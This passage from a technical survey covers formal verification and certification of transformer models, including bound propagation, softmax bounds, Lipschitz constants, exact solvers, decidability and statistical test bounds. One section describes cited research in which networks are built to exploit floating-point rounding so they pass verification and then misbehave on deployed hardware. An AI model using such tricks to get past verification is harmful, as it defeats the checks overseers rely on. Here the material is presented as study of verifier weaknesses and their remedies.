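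where the margin $m$ is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any other. The region is called a ball. With the most common measure of distance, it contains every $x'$ in which no coordinate has moved by more than $\varepsilon$. For text, $x$ is the list of embedding vectors of the prompt's tokens, because a token's identifier can't change by a small amount. Verification papers call an input certified if the proof succeeds.

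### Interval and linear bounds

The simplest method, interval propagation, carries a lowest and a highest possible value for every number through the network. Suppose the margin is

$$m(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}x + 0.1$$

for $x$ between −1 and 1, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$ is the nonlinear step in a feed-forward network. The true minimum is 0.1, at $x = 0$. Interval propagation finds that the first term is at least 0 and the second at least −0.5, which gives a lower bound of −0.4 and no certificate. The bound is too low because it combines values that can't occur together. The second term reaches −0.5 only at $x = 1$, where the first term is 1.

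Linear bound propagation tracks how each value depends on the input. CROWN, the best-known version, replaces every nonlinear step with one straight line above it and one below. If a ReLU's input can be negative or positive, any line $\alpha x$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU. With $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the terms in $x$ cancel and the verifier proves $m(x) \ge 0.1$. With $\alpha = 0$ or $\alpha = 1$, the bound is −0.4 again. The refinement alpha-CROWN therefore searches for good slopes.

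In a deep network, the verifier starts from the margin and works backwards. It replaces each value in the last layer with its lower line if the value raises the margin, and with its upper line if the value reduces it. It then does the same for the layer before, until only the input is left and $m(x') \ge w \cdot x' + b$. If each coordinate can move by at most $\varepsilon$, the smallest value of the right-hand side is

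$$w \cdot x + b - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

With 4,096 coordinates, an average $|w_i|$ of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the last term subtracts about 41 from the margin, so wide networks are hard to certify even at small radii.

The method is sound because each replacement can only lower the bound, so the true margin can't be below it. But a negative bound doesn't mean that the answer can change. The lines may simply have been too loose, in which case the result is a false alarm. (Complete solvers, discussed in the next section, can settle such cases on small networks.)

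### Products in attention

An ordinary feed-forward network multiplies its inputs only by fixed weights. Attention also multiplies queries by keys and softmax weights by values, and both factors in each product depend on the input. The verifier therefore has to bound the product of two variables with planes that lie above and below it.

Suppose $x$ is between 1 and 3 and $y$ is between −1 and 2. Intervals alone put $xy$ between −3 and 6. Two planes give upper bounds that depend on $x$ and $y$:

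$$xy \le 2x + y - 2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad xy \le -x + 3y + 3$$

The first plane exceeds $xy$ by exactly $(x-1)(2-y)$ and the second by $(3-x)(y+1)$. Neither expression can be negative in this region, so both bounds are sound. They are tight in different places:

| Point | True $xy$ | $2x + y - 2$ | $-x + 3y + 3$ | Average of the two planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

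Shi and colleagues, who published the first verifier for transformers in 2020, always used the first plane. Taking the lower of the two planes at each point would give a tighter bound, but the result would not be a plane, and the number of pieces would grow exponentially through the network. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) instead uses a weighted average of the planes, with weights $1 - \alpha$ and $\alpha$. Any such average is itself a plane and a sound bound. The paper's tool, BuFFeT, computes the average by writing the lower of two values $a$ and $b$ as $a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$ and replacing the ReLU with a line of slope $\alpha$, as CROWN does.

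The fast version of BuFFeT picks one of the two planes by checking whether their difference extends further above zero or below it. In the example, the difference is $3x - 2y - 5$, which ranges from −6 to 6, so the rule gives a tie. The formula in the paper would give a tie for every pair of ranges, so the rule can help only if the program computes the range of the difference more tightly than the formula does. The slow version adjusts $\alpha$ for every product by gradient descent to raise the bound on the final margin.

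Liu and colleagues tested BuFFeT on 1,400 tasks, 140 for each of ten models that classify reviews as positive or negative. In each task, the verifier searched for the largest radius within which one word's embedding could move without changing the prediction. On models with one layer, BuFFeT did little or no better than the method of Shi and colleagues. On models with six layers, the fast version certified radii up to 1.8 times as large and the slow version up to 3.6 times. The slow version took 34 to 97 times as long, averaging 16 minutes per task instead of 11 seconds on the six-layer model of film reviews. In a separate test on a three-layer model with a fixed radius, BuFFeT raised the bound on the margin by only 0.5% on average.

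In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) optimise the same family of averaged planes. They point out that every plane in the family exceeds $xy$ by the same amount on average (1.5 in the example), so the average gap gives no reason to prefer one. The verifier should choose whichever plane best proves the property in question. On models with up to three layers, their tool outperformed the method of Shi and colleagues in more than 85% of cases, but the gains were modest. For a three-layer model of Yelp reviews, the average certified radius rose from 0.0103 to 0.0112. One check at a fixed radius took up to 100 seconds instead of 21.

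They also tried a curved upper bound, which exceeds $xy$ by only 1.0 on average in the example. But the verifier needs a plane, so it uses one that touches the curved surface at a chosen point, which loses the closer fit. On a one-layer model of film reviews, these tangent planes did worse than the 2020 method.

### The softmax step

Once the verifier has bounds on the attention scores, it has to bound a weighted sum of the softmax outputs. Each token's coefficient in this sum measures how much attending to that token raises or lowers the margin. Suppose three tokens have coefficients −1, 0 and 1, and each score can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

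A simple method bounds each softmax output separately. The first output is at most $e/(e+2) \approx 0.576$, and the third is at least $1/(2e+1) \approx 0.155$. The weighted sum is therefore at least −0.421. No set of scores reaches this value, because the first output is largest when the middle score is 0 and the third is smallest when the middle score is 1.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, find the exact minimum. If all scores but one stay fixed, the weighted sum either never rises or never falls as that score increases. At a minimum, every score can therefore sit at one end of its range. They also prove that the tokens with the smallest coefficients take their highest scores and all the others their lowest. The verifier only has to sort the tokens by coefficient and try each place to divide the list:

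| Tokens at their highest score | Weighted sum |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| First | $(1-e)/(e+2) \approx -0.364$ |
| First and second | $(1-e)/(2e+1) \approx -0.267$ |
| All three | 0 |

The exact minimum is −0.364, so no sound method that uses only the ranges of the scores can give a tighter lower bound. If the rest of the network adds 0.4 to the margin, this bound proves that the margin stays positive, while the separate bounds give a lower bound of −0.021 on the margin and raise a false alarm. For 128 tokens, the verifier tries 129 divisions instead of about $3 \times 10^{38}$ combinations of high and low scores.

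Rezazadeh and Davoodi tested the method on small image classifiers that treat patches of an image as tokens. One model distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, using 16 tokens per image. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$, which lets every pixel change by about 8 of 255 grey levels, the method certified 77.8% of the correctly classified images, compared with 20.3% for CROWN. For a model that recognised all ten digits, with the same number of tokens and the same $\varepsilon$, it certified 1.2%, compared with 0.1% for CROWN. The second task is harder because the correct digit has to score higher than nine others, and the second model was also less accurate (87.5% compared with 99.2%).

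Exact softmax bounds remove only one source of slack. The method still treats the scores as independent, although the same pixels affect all of them, and it finds the worst case separately for each row of the attention matrix. In tests on clothing images, a model with a feed-forward network after attention had an ordinary accuracy of 71%. At a radius of 0.02, the share of images both correctly classified and certified rose from 5.6% to 14.0% with exact bounds. For most of the remaining images, nobody knows whether a small change could alter the model's answer.

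### How small the certified models are

The models in these studies are far smaller than current language models.

| Tested by | Most layers or blocks | Largest vector width | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezazadeh and Davoodi | 1 | 32 | Classify small images |
| Huang and colleagues | 3 | 256 | Positive or negative review |
| Liu and colleagues (BuFFeT) | 6 | 512 | Positive or negative review |
| For comparison: Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | Choose the next token |

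BuFFeT's six-layer models have about 9 million weights outside their embeddings, roughly a thousandth of Llama 3.1 8B's total. Their normalisation step leaves out the variance, so the verifier doesn't have to bound it.

Huang and colleagues state that the computation their method needs grows with the square of the number of neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has about 170 times as many layer outputs per token as their largest model, so a check that took 100 seconds would take about a month, even if the prompt were equally short and the calculation fitted in memory. The bounds would probably become too loose to be useful before the running time became impractical. In their tests on Yelp reviews, the average certified radius fell from 0.0275 with one layer to 0.0112 with three. Some of this decline may occur because the deeper models are less robust, but looser bounds would also reduce the certified radius.

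Generated text is harder to certify than a classifier's label. For a review classifier, a verifier needs one proof that one label scores higher than another. For a 30-token answer under greedy decoding, it would need 30 proofs, each showing that the chosen token scores higher than every other token in the vocabulary. If one proof failed, the rest of the answer would have no guarantee, because a different token could change everything after it. These methods might suit a guard classifier that checks a larger model's inputs, but they can't yet certify the larger model itself.

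### Certificates for fairness and toxicity

A ball in embedding space is useful only if it contains changes that matter to the application. In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026) shaped the embeddings before training the classifier so that the ball would contain such changes. In their main experiment, they turned records from the 1994 US census into sentences and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000. They wanted to prove that swapping gendered words would not change the prediction.

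The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the embeddings so that gendered words lie close together and unrelated words lie further apart, then freeze them.
2. Train a transformer classifier on top.
3. For each test sentence, find the largest radius at which the prediction provably stays the same while every word's embedding moves.
4. Issue a certificate if this radius is at least as large as the distance to the gendered alternatives.

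The verifier represents the possible values in each layer as a zonotope, which is a centre point plus a set of directions along which the values can move by limited amounts. Several values can depend on the same direction, so a zonotope keeps some of the relationships between values that plain intervals lose.

The method certified 90% of 50 census sentences for a model with eight transformer blocks but only 12% for one with ten, although both models had a test accuracy of 88%. The deeper model may be less fair or just harder to verify, and the method can't be used to tell which. Chen and colleagues describe the 50 sentences both as held out and as drawn from the training set, so these rates may not apply to new sentences. A second experiment used a three-block model that classified online comments as toxic or not with 95% accuracy. For half of 50 comments, the method certified that replacing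 toxic words with similar ones would not change the result.

The two census models have more blocks than any of the certified models in the table, but the vectors in all three of these classifiers are only eight numbers wide. The certificates also depend on specially trained embeddings, which placed the gendered words within 0.0003 of each other. Without these embeddings, "male" and "female" were 0.758 apart, and no sentence received a certificate. The certificates therefore mostly confirm that the developers have given the gendered words almost identical embeddings. They don't rule out unequal treatment through other details, such as a person's occupation. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that models can learn bias from features correlated with gender.

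An aviation assistant could use the same approach to merge different spellings of a call sign. It could not safely merge "climb" and "descend", even though embeddings often place such words close together because they appear in similar sentences. A ball large enough to include a word's synonyms may also include its opposite. If it does, a proof that the answer never changes within the ball would be evidence of a fault.

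### What a ball says about meaning

If each of 20 words in a sentence has five acceptable forms, the sentence has about 95 trillion versions. One proof over a ball that contains all these forms covers every version, which is more than any test campaign could check.

However, the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around a word's embedding may contain no other token's embedding, and the points between embeddings don't correspond to any text. A certificate for changes to that word then covers only the original sentence. For images or sensor readings, by contrast, most points in a small ball are inputs that could really occur.

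*NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) calls this mismatch between points and sentences the embedding gap. It reports that smaller balls are easier to verify but contain fewer unseen sentences. A high rate of certified inputs can therefore mean very little unless a paper also reports how many real sentences the regions contain.

A certified region can also contain sentences that should be classified differently. One of their classifiers had to recognise when a user was asking whether they were talking to a human. A language model rephrased one such question as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question. If this sentence's embedding falls inside the certified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it.

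Casadio and colleagues generate variations of a sentence with typing errors, changed words or new phrasing. They embed these and draw a box around them, rotated to fit the points more closely. The boxes were easier to verify than fixed-radius balls around a single sentence and contained more unseen variations. Training the classifier on difficult points inside the boxes improved the results further.

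Their proofs cover only a small classifier, though, and not the separate transformer that turns each sentence into a single vector. That transformer could map a new phrasing to a point outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. Verifiers that start from token embeddings avoid this problem, but their balls keep the number of tokens fixed. Adding the word "not" to a prompt inserts a token and shifts all later ones, so no ball around the original prompt covers the change. A misspelling can have the same effect if the tokeniser splits the misspelled word into a different number of tokens.

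An applicant would therefore have to define the allowed changes to the text, then show that the certified region contains all of them and nothing with a different meaning. Randomised smoothing, which a later section covers, can handle larger models and changes to whole words, but its guarantees are probabilistic.

### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast a function can change anywhere, instead of around one input. A function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

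$$\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \le L \, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

for all $x$ and $x'$. If the margin has constant 10 and its value at some input is 2, the answer can't change within a distance of 0.2. Once $L$ is known, the verifier only has to run the model once and divide.

Multiplying the constants of the layers in a chain gives a valid constant for the whole chain. The product grows quickly with depth, as the bound on rounding errors does. It is also usually far too high, because a change is amplified that much only if every layer amplifies it as much as possible, in the direction to which the next layer is most sensitive.

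Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2021). A small example shows why. Suppose each token is a single number that serves as its own query, key and value, and the three tokens are 0, $a$ and $-a$. All of the first token's attention scores are 0, so it gives each token a third of its attention and its output is 0. If the first token moves from 0 to a tiny number $t$, its attention shifts towards $a$ and away from $-a$, and its output becomes about

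$$\frac{2a^2 + 1}{3} \, t$$

With $a = 1$, the output moves as far as the input. With $a = 10$, it moves 67 times as far, and with $a = 100$, 6,667 times. No single constant bounds this ratio for every $a$. Kim and colleagues proposed a form of attention that has a finite constant. Its score depends on the distance between query and key instead of their dot product.

In a real model, normalisation limits the size of the vectors that enter attention. Standard attention therefore has a finite Lipschitz constant on these inputs, though it may be very large. Normalisation can also amplify changes, because it divides by the size of the vector. RMSNorm adds a small number, often $10^{-5}$, before taking the square root, to avoid dividing by zero. With that value, RMSNorm can enlarge a change to a vector close to zero by a factor of up to about 316, before multiplying by its learned weights.

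Developers can also limit the Lipschitz constant during training. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues did this in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) by restricting the size of the weight matrices after each update. A model with about 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound of 2 predicted Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy. A model with 145 million parameters matched an ordinary model's accuracy of about 39% on web text, but its bound exceeded $10^{260}$. With that bound, a margin of 10 would guarantee the answer only within a distance of $10^{-259}$, much smaller than the smallest positive number that FP32 can represent. The bound is valid but useless for certification. The true constant may be far lower, but nobody has proved a useful limit for such a model.

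### From the proof to the program

These methods prove properties of a network that computes with real numbers, but the deployed program rounds its results. The verifier usually rounds too, so rounding can cause errors in both the verifier's calculations and the program's output.

Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021) that rounding error can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. They adjusted the brightness of test images until a complete verifier could only just certify them, then searched the certified regions and found images that the network misclassified. They also built a network for which an incomplete verifier gave a wrong result. Incomplete verifiers are less likely to fail by accident, because their bounds are usually loose by more than the rounding error, but this looseness does not protect against a network designed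 to make them fail.

One remedy is for the verifier to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Rezazadeh and Davoodi describe a version of their softmax method that does this, and it gave valid bounds in all 361 test cases. But their published certification rates come from ordinary floating-point code. In one experiment on clothing images, all 70 certified margins were at least 0.0001, so rounding error probably didn't affect the outcome there, though this doesn't prove it.

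Rounding outwards guarantees that the bounds contain the exact real-number result, but the deployed program's result may fall outside them. Suppose a neuron adds $M$, 1 and $-M$ in FP32, where $M = 2^{25} = 33{,}554{,}432$. The exact total is 1. A verifier that adds $M$ and $-M$ first gets 1 without any rounding, so its lower and upper bounds are both 1. But FP32 numbers just above $M$ are 4 apart, so a program that adds $M$ and 1 first gets $M$, and its total is 0. If a later layer multiplies this total by 1,000, the output is 1,000 away from the proved value.

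Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity exploited this weakness in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025). They built networks that detect the order or precision of the additions and change their behavior accordingly. All the verifiers they tested failed to bound the deployed networks' outputs. An applicant who downloads weights from an outside supplier would have to consider this kind of attack, because the network could pass verification and then misbehave on the approved hardware.

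Several remedies could close the gap:

- Allow for rounding in the margin. If every deployed logit is within $E$ of its real-number value, a proved margin above $2E$ is enough. The dot-product bound given earlier holds for any order of addition and could help to establish $E$. For a deep transformer, however, a proved $E$ may be larger than any margin.
- Verify the exact sequence of operations. The applicant would fix the kernels, number formats and order of addition, and the verifier would bound the rounding in that sequence. A deterministic engine makes this easier, but a new GPU or compiler would require a new proof.
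- Use integer arithmetic, so that the order of addition no longer matters. The verifier must then analyse the integer model itself, including the steps that rescale and round its values.

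## Exact verification and its limits

Given enough time, a complete verifier can settle the cases that linear bounds leave open, either by proving the property or by returning an input that violates it.

### Searching for a counterexample

A complete verifier writes the network as a set of constraints, adds the opposite of the property, and asks a solver for values that satisfy everything at once. In the previous section's example, the margin was $m(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}x + 0.1$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. The verifier looks for an $x$ with $m(x) \le 0$ and considers two cases:

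- If $x \ge 0$, the ReLU returns $x$, so $m(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}x + 0.1$. This is 0 or less only if $x \le -0.2$, which contradicts $x \ge 0$.
- If $x < 0$, the ReLU returns 0, so $m(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}x + 0.1$. This is 0 or less only if $x \ge 0.2$, which contradicts $x < 0$.

Neither case has a solution, so the margin is always positive. If the constant were −0.1, the first case would allow $x = 0.1$, and the solver would return it as a counterexample.

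Within each case all the constraints are linear, and solvers handle linear constraints quickly. An SMT solver, which combines logical reasoning with arithmetic, does the splitting by logic. A mixed-integer solver uses a switch $z$ that must be 0 or 1. If $a$ is the ReLU's input, $y$ its output and $M$ a known limit on the size of $a$, the constraints are

$$a = y - s, \qquad 0 \le y \le M(1 - z), \qquad 0 \le s \le Mz$$

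When $z = 0$, $s$ must be 0 and $y = a$. When $z = 1$, $y$ must be 0. The limit $M$ can come from interval or linear bounds.

A network with 300 ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented an SMT solver that splits a ReLU into cases only when other ways of satisfying the constraints have failed. They tested it on 45 networks of this size from a prototype collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five possible instructions.

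One property was that the network never reports "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with another aircraft directly ahead. The solver proved this for all 42 networks concerned, taking an average of 11 minutes and 1,240 splits per network. It proved another property for 41 networks but ran out of time on the other four. The solver also found an input on which one network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace. Because the solver used floating-point arithmetic, Katz and colleagues do not guarantee that its proofs are sound.

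Current tools mostly combine splitting with the linear bounds of the previous section. If the bound is inconclusive, the tool splits the problem in two and computes a tighter bound for each half. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, works this way and uses a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer, lost 150 for a wrong one, and received no penalty for running out of time. A certification authority would probably want similar incentives, since a false proof is much worse than no proof.

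Transformers are harder to split into linear cases because softmax is curved even over narrow ranges and attention multiplies variables together. Dividing the input space into smaller and smaller pieces can still settle whether a property holds, provided it holds or fails by a clear margin, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

### What NP-completeness implies

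Katz and colleagues also gave a proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Suppose $p$, $q$ and $r$ are each 0 (false) or 1 (true). The expression

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - p - q - r)$$

is 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 otherwise. A network can compute one such expression for each condition in a puzzle and add up the results. With $n$ conditions, the total can reach $n$ only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could quickly find the largest possible output of any ReLU network could therefore quickly solve any puzzle of this kind, and computer scientists know of no method that does so.

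Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the proof. They showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, but solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many other nodes the network has.

Because exact verification is NP-complete, no method is fast on every network unless P = NP, but a particular network may still be quick to verify. The collision avoidance networks needed about a thousand splits instead of $10^{90}$, because once the solver had fixed a few ReLUs as on or off, many others had only one possible state. An applicant can make verification easier by training the network for it or by narrowing the permitted inputs.

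An authority can check a counterexample by running the network once. But because of this result, a proof that no counterexample exists may be exponentially long, and the authority then has to trust the solver or check a very large file.

### Texts of any length

Theorists often ask whether any text, of any length, can make a transformer give a certain output, such as "climb". Some versions of this question are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly for every transformer, even with unlimited time.

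| Model | Permitted text | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention, no limit on numerical precision | Any length | Undecidable |
| Softmax attention, fixed precision, no position information | Any length | Decidable |
| Hard attention (each position attends to one token) | Any length | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Any transformer with fixed precision | Up to a length cap | Decidable by trying every text |

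*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) cites a 2026 paper by Sälzer and others for the first result. The second follows from *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025), which translates each such transformer into a formula in a simple logic. Algorithms can decide whether any text satisfies such a formula.

Decidable questions can still take an enormous amount of computation to answer. Sälzer and others showed in 2025 that with fixed-width arithmetic the question is at least NEXP-hard, so even checking a proposed answer may take exponential time. Their result applies to transformers that can mix soft and hard attention. For hard attention alone, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that the question is EXPSPACE-complete, so under standard assumptions the worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with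 the size of the transformer. Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same texts is equally hard.

Their proof uses transformers that recognise only correct records of a long computation. In a simple version, the text must list binary numbers in increasing order, such as 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on. At each number, the transformer uses attention to find the previous one and checks that the new number is exactly 1 larger. A more elaborate version, whose size grows only polynomially with $n$, accepts no text shorter than $2^{2^n}$ tokens. With $n = 5$, the shortest accepted text has more than 4 billion tokens, so a server with a cap of 131,072 tokens could never receive it.

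A deployed language model has a fixed number of bits, and its fixed vocabulary and length cap allow only finitely many prompts. A verifier could in principle run the model on all of them. Exact verification of a deployed model is therefore decidable, and the obstacle is the amount of computation it requires.

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that no single transformer with fixed precision is Turing complete, even if it may write out intermediate steps. A system is Turing complete if it can carry out any computation that a computer with unlimited memory could. For example, the sums 1+1, 1+1+1 and so on all have different answers, but at some length the position codes start to repeat and small attention weights round to zero, so the model must get some of the sums wrong.

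An agent that combines such transformers with simple tools and unlimited external memory can be Turing complete, according to the same paper. No algorithm can decide for every such agent whether it will ever finish. An applicant who gives a model tools and a memory file would therefore have to cap the number of steps and the file size, as well as the prompt length.

Results about unlimited lengths can also look more useful than they are. Qiao and colleagues prove that, in exact arithmetic, changing one token before the last in a text of $n$ tokens changes the output of an $L$-layer transformer by at most

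$$C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n}$$

where $C$ depends on the model. For very long texts, this bound approaches zero. With 32 layers, however, it keeps growing until the text reaches about 29 trillion tokens, so it gives no useful guarantee at practical lengths.

### When trying every prompt is possible

Trying every prompt is infeasible for free text, but it may be the best complete method for a narrow function. Suppose an aircraft assistant accepts only 20 types of request, each with one of 50 runways and one of 1,000 altitudes. One machine could run all one million prompts in about 28 hours at 0.1 seconds each.

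With greedy decoding and a deterministic engine, the results would settle whether a property holds, provided a program can check that property in the outputs. A later section discusses whether safety properties can take that form. The results would also reflect the actual chip's rounding, which most verifiers leave out. If the assistant could see earlier messages, the number of prompts would grow far too large.

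### Proving what one circuit does

A verifier can also examine just the part of a model that carries out one task. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained networks compute their answers, call such a part a circuit. They treat attention heads and feed-forward blocks as the nodes of a graph and look for a small set of connections that is enough to perform the task.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, tried to prove properties of such circuits. The main task was to close a quotation with the same kind of quote mark that opened it. To extract a circuit, Somani set the contributions of all other connections to zero. The verifier then checked four properties over a fixed list of prompts:

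- The circuit chooses the same quote mark as a simple reference program.
- Changes to irrelevant parts of the text do not affect the choice.
- Every connection is needed for at least one prompt.
- The choice stays the same if every number in the circuit's final vector moves by up to 0.01.

For a model with about 8,000 parameters, a solver proved all four properties on 128 prompts. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, attention produced constraints that were too complex for the solver, so Somani changed the model.

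| Original operation | Replacement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GELU, the nonlinear step in feed-forward blocks | Leaky ReLU | It consists of two straight lines |
| Softmax | Sparsemax | It is made of linear pieces and gives some tokens exactly zero weight |
| Layer normalisation | Fixed scaling, introduced by further training | It needs no square root or division by a variable |
| Query–key scores in the selected heads | A short program using token identities and positions | It doesn't multiply variables by each other |

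The final circuit's three connections run from the embedding to the first feed-forward block, from that block to one programmed attention head, and from that head to the logits. The verifier proved all four properties for 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds, using exact fractions. It had almost nothing to search, because each prompt fixed the program's choices and the sign of every Leaky ReLU's input.

The result is narrow because it compares only two tokens, covers only the listed prompts and applies to the rebuilt model. Somani also preserved a counterexample outside the list. Somani acknowledges that running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would have been enough to verify the first property. The fourth property needs a proof because it covers infinitely many changes to the final vector.

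The failed attempts are also informative for a certifier. For a similar task with brackets, Somani first found a circuit that was right on all 256 prompts used to select it but wrong on 9 of 256 new ones. A second circuit, selected on 512 prompts, was wrong on 1 of 256 new ones. The only circuit that got every new prompt right included all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it hardly simplified the model.

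### Shorter proofs from understanding the model

Understanding how a model works can also shorten a proof about all its inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward block. The proofs give a lower limit on accuracy over all inputs. This limit could be compared with the exact accuracy, because the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs are few enough to try them all.

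| Proof method | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Reduce inputs to at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The models attend much more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. The second method in the table is possible because attention averages the contributions of the four numbers. To cover the input 3, 17, 50, 9, the verifier checks simpler inputs such as 3, 3, 50, 9 and 17, 17, 50, 9. If the model outputs 50 for all the simpler inputs, it must also output 50 for the original input.

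In the third method, numbers far below the maximum get very little attention, so the verifier can assume the worst about the whole group instead of checking each one. This saves computation but lowers the proved accuracy because, like interval propagation, it combines worst cases that may never occur together.

Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of such errors as the main obstacle to larger proofs. One matrix in their models, a product of four matrices, nearly matched a simple pattern in which larger numbers get more attention. Replacing the whole product with that pattern caused little error. When they simplified the four matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the error bound became orders of magnitude larger and the proof guaranteed nothing, even though the model had only one layer.

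*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later studies that use the method, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). No compact proof appears to exist for a language model trained on ordinary text. A proof for such a model would also have to cover its feed-forward blocks and normalisation, both of which Gross and colleagues left to future work.

### From a circuit to the whole model

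A proof about a circuit applies to the whole model only if nothing outside the circuit can change the answer. Somani's fourth property makes it possible to state how much outside influence is acceptable. Suppose the circuit prefers token $y$ to token $t$ by a margin $m$, and $u_y$ and $u_t$ are the corresponding rows of the output matrix. The preference holds as long as every number in the final vector moves by less than

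$$\frac{m}{\sum_i |u_{y,i} - u_{t,i}|}$$

The smallest value for any of the 1,280 prompts was 0.015. If the rest of the model always changed each number in the final vector by less than that, the whole model would provably choose the same quote mark. The other heads and feed-forward blocks almost certainly change the vector by much more, since they do most of the computation for predicting ordinary text. The right quote mark would also have to score higher than the tens of thousands of other tokens in the model's vocabulary.

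Somani instead ran the whole rebuilt model on the 1,280 prompts, and it chose the right quote mark every time. This answers the two-token question for those prompts without inferring anything from the circuit. For other prompts, there is no bound on what the parts of the model outside the circuit contribute.

Another approach is to simplify every block of the model and bound the total error. *BlockCert* (2025) includes a theorem of this kind, checked in Lean. If block $i$ differs from its simplified version by at most $e_i$, and each later block $j$ enlarges a change by a factor of at most $L_j$, the usual bound on the total error is

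$$\sum_i e_i \prod_{j > i} L_j$$

With three blocks, each with an error of 0.01 and a factor of 2, the total error is at most 0.07. However, this bound grows exponentially with depth, like the bound on rounding error. *BlockCert* also measures how closely the simplified blocks match the originals only on particular prompts, so a guarantee for all prompts would need a separate proof of each $e_i$.

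Models can also have more than one route to the same answer. In the GPT-2-sized model, before any attention head had been replaced, Somani switched off the two heads that seemed to close quotations, and the model still chose correctly for 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. A dangerous behaviour could also have more than one route, so proving that one circuit never produces it, or removing that circuit, would not rule out the others.

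## Statistical bounds from testing

When a proof is not feasible, an applicant can run the model on many test cases and calculate an upper limit on how often it fails. The limit holds with a stated confidence, whatever the model's size or internal workings.

### How many tests a failure rate needs

Suppose a model fails each test independently with probability $p$. The chance that it passes $n$ tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound after a clean run is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

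$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures | Time at one test per second |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | about 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| $10^{-5}$ | about 300,000 | 3.5 days |
| $10^{-9}$ | about 3 billion | 95 years |

The 95% describes the procedure. At most one test campaign in 20 gives a bound below the true failure rate.

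The Clopper–Pearson method extends this to tests with some failures. After $k$ failures, the upper bound is the value of $p$ at which the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer failures is 5%. One failure raises the bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, and three raise it to about $7.8/n$. Small tests give weak bounds even when there are no failures. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), which tests rules for when a model should decline a question, reports a bound of 7% after no errors in 41 cases and 13% after none in 22.

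### The classic objection and the replies to it

In 1993, two pairs of researchers argued that testing could not demonstrate the failure rates that the most critical software needs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a permitted failure probability of $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be about $10^{10}$ hours, so waiting for one failure would take 1.14 million years with a single copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating the trend didn't help much. For six experimental programs, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

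Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion from the other direction. If an observer starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it run for $t_0$ hours without failure, the probability that it survives another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

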